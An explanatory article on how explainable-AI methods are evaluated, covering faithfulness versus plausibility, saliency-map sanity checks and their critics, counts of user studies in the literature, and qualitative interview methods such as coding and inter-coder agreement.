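# Quantitative and qualitative evaluation of explainable AI, and how a metric supports a broader claim

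## What it means to evaluate an explanation by numbers or by judgement

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. Many current models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output by reading those parameters. XAI researchers therefore build methods that produce explanations. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of some aspect of how a model reasons, works or behaves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate XAI, that two methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same output. Someone then has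 to decide which explanation is good, using evidence that ranges from a few examples printed in a paper to computed scores and experiments with users.

### A classifier and its explanations

A model here is a function, learned from data, that takes an input and returns an output. For example, a program that sorts newsgroup posts into two classes, "Christianity" and "Atheism", takes the text of a post and returns a probability for each class. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin used such a classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. LIME estimates how much each word matters by removing words from the post and recording how the output changes. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, which seems like a reason to trust it, but for one post LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no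 connection to either class.

*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) gives a numerical example for a similar classifier. The model gives a post a probability of 0.58 for atheism. The word "Posting" has a score of 0.15, so without it the probability would fall to 0.58 − 0.15 = 0.43.

A list of words with scores is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its importance to one output. A heat map, or *saliency map*, shows these scores drawn over an image. A *rationale* keeps only the set of important words, without their scores. A *counterfactual explanation* shows a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. In the example with numbers, if the model behaves as the score implies, the same post without "Posting" would get a probability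 of 0.43 for atheism and 0.57 for Christianity, so it would be a counterfactual explanation.

Whether it does is a matter of *faithfulness*, also called correctness or fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Anyone with access to the classifier can check the claim about "Posting" by deleting the word and running the model again. If the probability drops by 0.01 instead of 0.15, the score misdescribes the model. *Plausibility* is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The newsgroup explanation is very implausible but probably faithful. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those belong to the class "Atheism". A model trained on them could easily use the word as a shortcut. The explanation exposed a defect in the dataset that the accuracy figure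 did not reveal. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "faith" would have looked more plausible but might well have been false for this model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, with faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains the decisions of a separate model. It learns to write sentences that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that these match how the model decided. A judge who relied on such text when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be in perhaps the worst position of all, with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not assess faithfulness by judging how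 good an explanation is. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reasoned, so they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

### Three contrasts in one phrase

Researchers usually divide the evidence about explanations into "quantitative" and "qualitative". This division mixes three contrasts: the form of the result (numbers or words), its origin (a computation or people), and its scope (one property of the explanation or its overall quality). *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review that describes much of the literature as "a qualitative evaluation of user satisfaction" through questionnaires and interviews. A questionnaire with rating scales produces numbers and an interview produces words, but both collect data from people. Dembinsky and colleagues describe anecdotal evidence as "small-scale qualitative validation", so the word "qualitative" covers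 both a planned interview study and an author's quick look at three pictures.

Four common kinds of evidence show how the contrasts come apart.

| Evidence | Form | Origin | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | Number | Computation | One property: faithfulness |
| Satisfaction rating | Number | Users | The user's feeling of understanding, often taken for overall quality |
| Interview | Words | Users | Whatever the questions and answers cover |
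| Author's reading of a heat map | Words | The author | Overall impression, mostly of plausibility |

A deletion score generalizes the check on "Posting". A program removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. The score doesn't depend on users' opinions, although a researcher still has to choose what to delete and how to measure the change.

The satisfaction rating is also a number, but it measures how users feel. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, the explanations and the interface. Averaging two hundred ratings gives a more precise result, but it still does not measure whether users do understand or whether the explanation is faithful. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025),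 in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. If so, the common experiment that compares a new explanation with no explanation on satisfaction provides almost no information about quality, however large the sample.

A measured improvement in what users do does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the model when the highlighted words look sensible and distrust it when they see commas, so they make better decisions. The system is useful and the gain in performance is a valid measurement, but every explanation is false about the model by design. Someone who reports the gain as evidence of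 faithfulness has its origin and form right but its scope wrong.

Interviews can reveal misunderstandings that ratings miss. Suppose a user reads "Posting: 0.15" as the share of atheist posts that contain the word. A rating of four out of five would not reveal the mistake, but asking the user what the score means could. Researchers can also combine quantitative and qualitative evaluation. In one study listed in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), Veldhuis and colleagues evaluated explanations quantitatively, on criteria such as realism and sparsity, and also gathered qualitative feedback, with eight DNA experts as the evaluators.

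The author's reading of a heat map has the weakest claim of the four, though not because it is expressed in words. Suppose the map for a photograph of a dog highlights the dog's head, and the author concludes that the method works. Dembinsky and colleagues explain why this inference is unsafe. The model and the explanation method may each be sound or flawed, which gives four combinations, and a person who relies on visual plausibility would reach the correct conclusion in only one. A sensible map can come from a sound method applied to a sound model, or from a faulty method that hides a model's reliance on the background. A strange explanation is also ambiguous, since "Posting" could have been LIME's error, though it was more likely the classifier's.

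### Levels of evaluation and separate properties

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead, distinguished by who takes part and what they are asked to do. Most later taxonomies build on this scheme.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has domain experts do the real task, or part of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanations, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people would help. *Human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation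 (forward simulation), or state what would have to change in the input for the output to change. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal definition of some desirable quality, such as a small number of features, as a proxy, meaning an easier-to-obtain substitute for what one wants to measure.

These levels refine the contrast between computation and people but leave the other two contrasts open. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim call the choice between two explanations a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". If 80% of participants preferred a list containing "God" to one containing "Posting", the 80% would be a count of judgements about plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that many current taxonomies reduce the levels to two, human-centred and computer-centred. This is convenient, but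 it groups a radiologist at work with an online volunteer doing a toy task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ranked the levels by more than cost. They consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the measure, but they also allow proxies when a method is immature or such experiments would be unethical. Their general rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Researchers can count a model's parts to show that it is more compact, but to show that it helps doctors they need to test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

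Nauta and colleagues address the third contrast, between one property and overall quality. They separate twelve properties of explanations, each of which a researcher can assess by degree, rather than treating a model as simply explainable or not. Six concern content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation, and context, coherence and controllability concern the user.

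Five of them are enough to show why separating them is useful. Correctness is another name for faithfulness. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. The three words from the newsgroup post may all matter to the classifier, but forty others may together matter more. Continuity requires similar explanations for similar inputs, so adding a comma that barely changes the output should barely change the scores. Compactness is the explanation's size, and coherence is its agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, or plausibility. Improving one property can worsen another, which an average over the properties would hide. Each word added for completeness makes the explanation less compact, and the explanation containing "Posting" is low on coherence because it is probably high on correctness.

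The list of twelve is one proposal among several. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups under seven headings. These include fidelity, plausibility and parsimony, as well as efficiency, which is not among the twelve. There is also no agreement on how high a score has to be. Löfström and colleagues reviewed fifteen surveys of evaluation criteria and found no thresholds for acceptable quality, so a comparison can show that one method is better than another even if both are inadequate.

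### How papers evaluate in practice

To find out what researchers do when they present a new method, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large conferences, mostly in AI, machine learning and data mining, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search covered 2014 to 2020 and returned 606 papers. After removing companion papers such as workshop papers and tutorials, and then papers off the topic, they had 361, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. Among these 312:

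- 33% offered anecdotal evidence only, meaning a few example explanations that look convincing;
- 58% applied some quantitative evaluation;
- 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts.

The shares overlap, because a paper can contain both a computed metric and a user study. About sixteen papers involved domain experts (23% of 22% of 312). Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. A paper can therefore stay out of the anecdotal third by computing how closely its heat maps match what people expected to see, which measures plausibility.

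In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) arrived at a far lower figure for studies with people. They searched Scopus, a broad database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract. A second search narrowed these to 253 papers whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The researchers read the 253 papers, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a human study in 128, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

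Most of the gap between 22% and 0.7% comes from what each team counted. Nauta and colleagues calculated their share only over papers that introduce a method, which should include an evaluation. The Scopus search covers any paper with matching words in its abstract, including work that applies an existing method to new data or uses explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a refined search might yield a smaller, more relevant set. The venues differ too, but it's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the figure, since Scopus covers both human-computer interaction research, where user studies are common, and applied fields, where they may be rare.

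The keywords matter at least as much. The second search did not include the phrase "user study". If an abstract described a user study with forty nurses but contained none of the listed phrases, the paper would be among the 18,001 that nobody read and that were counted as having no human study. The figure of 128 is therefore a lower bound, and other counts suggest that the true number is well above it. In Nauta and colleagues' review, 22% of 312 papers is about 69 papers, from twelve conferences alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) analysed 97 core papers with human evaluation from five years. Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That reply supports their broad complaint that tests with people are uncommon much better than it supports the title of their paper.

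The same 128 papers are also 54% of the 237 on-topic papers that the team read. All three percentages are correct, but each uses a different denominator. The count of 128 is itself generous, because it includes papers that asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, and 13 papers that did not report how many people took part.

A more recent count falls between the other two. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included a user study and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The 11% doesn't necessarily mean that the share has halved from the earlier 22%, because the two counts used different venues, search terms and readers. The team compared the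 model's answers with their own on 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and the answers agreed in 88% of them. If the 12% error rate held for the question about user studies, it would be about as large as the 11% estimate itself.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had checked the explanations in a recent project. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge, twelve had used quantitative metrics and four had run a user study (respondents could tick several answers). Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Asked about difficulties, fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

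## Examples chosen for inspection

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to look at it. Researchers run a new method on some inputs, show a few results and comment on what seems right about them, for instance that the heat map for a photograph of a bird covers the bird. Readers then judge whether they agree. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers they reviewed offered no other evidence, and they note that such examples may be cherry-picked. A convincing example passes only a first test of face validity, meaning that the explanation looks right on the surface.

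Examples are still useful because, unlike a table of scores, they show what an explanation looks like, including whether it marks single pixels or broad patches. They can reveal gross failures, such as a method that returns nearly the same map for every photograph. They also suggest hypotheses. For instance, an explanation that contains "Posting" is a good reason to count how often the word occurs in the training data. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, call intuition an indispensable first step but complain that researchers often stop there.

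### What looking cannot settle

Suppose a method gives a sensible-looking map for one photograph in ten and clutter for the rest. A researcher who runs it on 1,000 photographs will have about 100 sensible-looking maps, enough to fill a six-map figure without showing any of the clutter. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people can also cherry-pick unintentionally.

Readers who know that a photograph shows a bird will tend to accept any map that brings out the bird's outline. This is confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting such maps to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots.

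An explanation that looks odd may accurately describe a flawed model, as the one with "Posting" probably did, so rejecting odd explanations doesn't solve the problem. A researcher who adjusts a method until its maps look sensible may be removing the maps that reveal the model's mistakes.

### Replacing the model with a random one

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test saliency maps without knowing the correct map. Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to classify anything, so a map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal.

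The network processes an image in layers, from the bottom layer, which receives the pixels, to the top layer, which outputs a score for each class. The test runs as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
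4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, with similar results. They used a photograph classifier, Inception v3, and smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Their similarity measures included Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). They calculated it with and without the plus and minus signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch.

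| Method | How it scores a pixel | What happens as the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | The map barely changes |
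| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM | The map barely changes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | The signs scramble but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two | The signs scramble but the object stays visible |

An object can stay visible in the map of a random network. If four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.0, where the zeros are background, and the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, then gradient × input gives 0, 0, 0.45 and −0.4. With random gradients of −0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −0.4, it gives 0, 0, −0.45 and −0.4. One sign has flipped, but the background is still zero and the object still stands out. In the experiment with Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between the original and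 randomized maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation without signs stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird.

The maps from guided backpropagation closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. A map of a bird's edges highlights the bird, so it looks like an explanation of why a model answered "bird".

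In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the new labels. It could only do this by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave most of the digit positive scores. Adebayo and colleagues argue by analogy that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Dembinsky and colleagues note that researchers could extend the label test from feature attributions to any type of explanation if they can measure how similar two explanations are.

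A method that fails these tests is a poor choice for finding errors in a model, but a pass is much less informative. For example, a method could compute the gradient map and then reverse the ranking, so that the least important pixel comes first. Its maps would change with the weights as much as the gradient's do, so it would pass despite being wrong about every image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes the tests as a way to rule methods out, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls them necessary but not sufficient.

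### Objections to the test

Later critics accept that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they dispute what a high or low similarity score shows about the explanation method.

One difficulty is that the outcome of the four-pixel calculation depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that integrated gradients fails on unsigned scores but passes on signed ones.

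Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make the maps for a trained network and a random network similar even if the saliency method is sound. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only thing there, so a map for the trained network should highlight it and a map for the random network may reasonably do the same. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learned and which images the researcher uses for the comparison.

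Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from a random network's map. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group, which it did with an accuracy of about 0.77. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the whole picture for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully run test may be too weak to separate the available methods. However, their evidence is mostly example maps, and it shows only that guided backpropagation depends on the model in some tasks. On ordinary photographs of single objects, it may still produce maps that look the same for trained and untrained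 networks.

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests of guided backpropagation, and they offer two reasons why the tests disagree. The method does badly under randomization. But when they blurred the patches each map ranked highest and recorded how far the class score fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

Noisy maps score well on this test because of its similarity measure, SSIM. SSIM multiplies two terms, one of which depends on the covariance of the two maps, or how much their values rise and fall together. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero, which is an excellent result on this test. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

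Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of signals get random weights, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other, the paper's formula implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in such a network, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

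This argument is strongest for the early steps of the procedure and weaker for the last step, where no trained layer remains and guided backpropagation's explanations had still barely changed in the original experiments. Binder and colleagues admit that blurring produces partly unrealistic images. They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the explanation, not to rank two methods that both pass.

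### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the test but often claim less from it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces an explanation method, cites Binder and colleagues' objections and uses the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *LAYER* (2025) reports that saliency dropped after randomization on scans of people with low back pain, and concludes only that saliency relies on learned weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't support that, since the reversed ranking would also give low similarity.

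*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather models, compares the trained model's explanations with those of models whose weights were all randomized at once, using five different random seeds. It also compares the random models' explanations with one another. The trained model's explanations were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other. The two similarities would be about equal if the method produced pure noise (both low) or only traced the input (both high). The second comparison therefore partly answers the objection about noise.

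Comparison with random networks has also spread from saliency maps to other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got statistically significant "responses" from a standard analysis. The paper proposes a random network as the null hypothesis for any finding about a trained one, but calls passing this comparison "a low bar". Results vary between procedures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated scores for features of language models were often similar for trained and random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which uses a different procedure, reports that none of 175 features reached the paper's threshold in random versions of two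 language models, while 11 did in a random version of a third.

### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers also choose examples to explain parts of a model, such as a neuron, which is a single unit in a network. They commonly find the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. BERT is a language model whose final layer represents a sentence by 768 numbers, one per neuron.

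Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have had a clear interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the team had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern, so about half of the random sets looked meaningful to at least one annotator.

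The top sentences therefore did share something, but the team also tested random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of the neurons), and both annotators found patterns in 82% of them. So a shared theme is not evidence that a particular neuron is a special unit of meaning. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest in any direction within one dataset are therefore often close together and share a theme, but another dataset has different sentences there. Within individual datasets, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady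 trend in all four datasets.

They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by counting the datasets that each neuron's top prompts came from. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two datasets, though the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur.

### From an impression to a prediction

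Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers should turn impressions like these into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Their example is neurons that respond selectively to a feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation of the network's function" is untestable, because it is unclear what evidence would count against it. The claim that selective neurons should exist if selectivity matters is testable but weak, since such neurons could exist without doing anything important. A better hypothesis predicts that switching those neurons off will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts how much accuracy will fall and for which images. For example, switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations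 of neurons, in which case switching off a combination should reduce accuracy more.

One team found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing that neuron had minimal effect on the model's ability to detect sentiment.

The same steps work for a heat map that highlights a dog's head. The impression that the model uses the head can be turned into a prediction that blurring the head lowers the score for "dog" more than blurring an equally large area elsewhere. Since the map may only trace edges, the comparison area should be the one outside the head with the strongest edges. Suppose the score is originally 0.90. If it falls to 0.40 when the head is blurred and to 0.80 when the other area is, the prediction holds for that photograph. If it falls to 0.45 and 0.42, the prediction fails, and the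 map did no better than an edge detector.

One photograph is still only anecdotal evidence, so the researcher would draw perhaps 200 at random and decide beforehand what result would count as failure. The sample should include photographs where the map highlights something other than the head, such as the grass. In those photographs, blurring the grass should have a larger effect than blurring the head. Otherwise the experiment may show only that heads matter to this model, which could be true even if the maps were useless.

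*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods that intervene inside a model come closer to this standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that current causal interpretations are still structurally limited, and that a properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

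### Making examples better evidence

A researcher can easily improve a figure of examples by choosing the examples at random. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for example, computes its randomization scores on 32 randomly drawn pet photographs per seed, and the same approach would work for choosing which pictures to print. Random examples, unlike hand-picked ones, allow a rough inference about the rest. If 20 random explanations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), but it's unlikely to be 50%.

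Before looking at the examples, the researcher has to define failure by the result of a check, such as whether blurring the highlighted area lowered the score more than blurring the comparison area, rather than by whether an example looks odd. The figure should then include failures as well as successes. If there is room for only a few pictures, Leavitt and Morcos suggest showing where each one lies in the distribution of the quantity of interest. The caption can state the selection rule in one sentence: "From 200 random test images, we show the ones with the largest, median and smallest drop in score after blurring."

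## Interviews, think-aloud sessions and open answers

In a qualitative study, the researcher shows explanations to other people, records what they say, and analyses the whole record with a procedure that someone else could follow. The data usually come from interviews, open questions that people answer in their own words, and think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they work. By contrast, an author who prints a few examples usually interprets them alone.

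Interviews, think-aloud sessions and open answers differ from anecdotal evidence, though they are easily confused with it because both rely on words and small numbers. An author can leave a bad heat map out of a figure, but a participant's comment that the heat map is useless stays in the data. Researchers also decide who will take part and what to ask before the first session, which makes it harder to find only what they hoped to find.

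### One study, step by step

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people understand common types of explanation. The model sorted mushrooms into two classes, edible and inedible or poisonous, with 99.97% accuracy, using features such as the height and colour of the stalk. The explanations were on 14 slides. Some had charts from LIME or from SHAP, another method that gives each feature a score. Others showed counterfactual explanations or rules listing conditions under which the model would almost always give the same answer.

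In *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues (2024) asked candidates to rate their own knowledge of mushrooms and data visualization, then chose 39 people in three groups: 13 mushroom experts, 8 computing students and 18 students of social sciences and humanities. The researchers chose these groups because they differ in the two kinds of knowledge most likely to affect how people read the slides, so the sample doesn't represent the public as a random one would. Most of the experts held official Polish accreditation as mushroom identifiers, so their expertise didn't rest on self-ratings.

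Participants went through the slides and answered questions about them, such as what they learned from a chart about distinguishing edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The students also classified three mushrooms, put the slides in the order they found most useful and removed any they didn't need. Thinking aloud is demanding and can feel unnatural, so participants first heard a recording of someone doing it on an unrelated website. When they fell silent for long, the interviewer asked a neutral question, such as what they were looking at, because a question like "Is this chart confusing?" would have suggested an answer.

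Software transcribed the sessions, and the researcher who had run each one corrected the transcript by hand. The next step was *coding*, attaching short labels (codes) to passages of text. If a participant says "I don't know what the red dots mean", a researcher might apply the codes "difficulty" and "SHAP chart". Two researchers independently drew up codes from the material, and the team developed these into a *codebook*, a list of codes with their meanings. Researchers then group related codes into *themes*, patterns that run through the interviews. This process is called *thematic analysis*.

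### Agreement between coders, and when to stop

If a codebook is clear, two people who apply it separately should mostly choose the same codes. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement, p₀, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two coders each apply the code "misreading" to 10 of 100 passages, and only 5 of these passages are the same. They agree on 90 passages, the 5 that both labelled and the 85 that neither did, even though each coder did not label half of the misreadings that the other found. Two coders who picked their ten at random would agree on about 82 passages (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

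A low kappa early on is useful because it shows that some definitions are unclear. In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), an interview study on a different subject, two coders began with a kappa of 0.32. They discussed every disagreement, clarified the definitions and reached 0.71 on a new set of passages. The new passages mattered because the coders had already settled their differences on the old ones.

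An average can also look acceptable when some codes score poorly. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a study of image-generating software, the weighted average was 0.67, but the values for single codes ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. The codes at the two extremes had only three instances and one instance in the sample, so neither value means much.

Some qualitative researchers don't want an agreement figure. In *reflexive* thematic analysis, the themes are openly the researcher's own interpretation, and another researcher might reasonably arrive at different ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) distinguishes this from its own approach, which uses an explicit codebook, independent coders and a measure of agreement. Bobek and colleagues describe their analysis as reflexive. Their three coders worked together and agreed on changes to the codes as they went, so there are no independent codings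 to compare. This is fine for finding themes but is a problem when they count codes.

Researchers often stop interviewing at *saturation*, the point where new interviews no longer bring up new themes. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), on what regulated industries need from AI design tools, reports that no new themes emerged after six interviews. There could still be others, since a need shared by one person in ten has a 53% chance of being absent from a random sample of six people (0.9⁶ = 0.53). Saturation suggests that the common themes have come up, but only for the kind of participant interviewed and the questions asked.

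### What people say that nobody thought to measure

When the interviewer showed the mushroom experts a chart, they sometimes ignored it and talked about the biology of mushrooms instead. A score for right and wrong answers could easily have hidden this behaviour. Bobek and colleagues coded it as "omission" and identified two reasons for it. Some experts couldn't read the chart and made up for it by showing what they did know. Others refused to interpret the chart because they thought its data didn't help identify the species, and all 13 experts held that a mushroom's toxicity depends on its species. A clearer chart would help only the first group.

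In a short questionnaire, the experts rated the explanations as rather understandable. But according to the analysis of their sessions, they didn't try to work out how the model had produced its results, and used the charts mainly to judge the dataset. Anyone who had only the questionnaire would probably have concluded that the explanations worked.

The students, by contrast, tried to decipher the charts but rarely asked whether the data matched real mushrooms. General skill at reading charts made no significant difference to how they interpreted the explanations. Some trusted AI so much that they said they would abandon their own extensive knowledge of mushrooms in its favour.

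Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (*Clinicians' Voice*, 2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields such as general practice, oncology and surgery. Each interview lasted about 30 minutes and followed a list of open questions. The interviewer also showed a toy example with three types of explanation: feature scores, a counterfactual explanation and a model made of short rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the scores, which they could take in at a glance, but one found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". If the interviewer had asked only which explanation they preferred, the answers would have shown that simplicity appealed to them, but not that it also gave one of them a reason for doubt. One objection to counterfactual explanations was that they draw attention away from the patient in the room to a hypothetical one.

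In about half of the interviews, the clinician brought up the model's background unprompted, wanting to know what data the developers had trained it on, how they had validated it and how large the sample was. One clinician also said that doctors can trust a device and still find it hard to take responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". A trust rating wouldn't show this, because a doctor could give the device the highest score and still not want to use it.

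The same pattern appears across many studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies, of which 41 were purely quantitative, 10 purely qualitative and 31 mixed. It also recorded which methods researchers used to evaluate each property. The table gives the number of studies for five of these properties, and a study can appear in more than one column.

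| Property | Questions with fixed answers | Interviews, think-aloud sessions or open answers | Behaviour or computed metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 11 | 1 | – |
| Size of the explanation | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Structure of the explanation | 2 | 6 | – |
| Curiosity | – | 3 | 1 |
| Performance on the task | – | – | 23 |

Researchers almost always used fixed questions to measure satisfaction, but size and structure came up mainly in what participants said. In six studies, trust came up in the qualitative analysis even though researchers hadn't explicitly asked about it. In two others, participants pointed out that the system didn't show how certain the model was.

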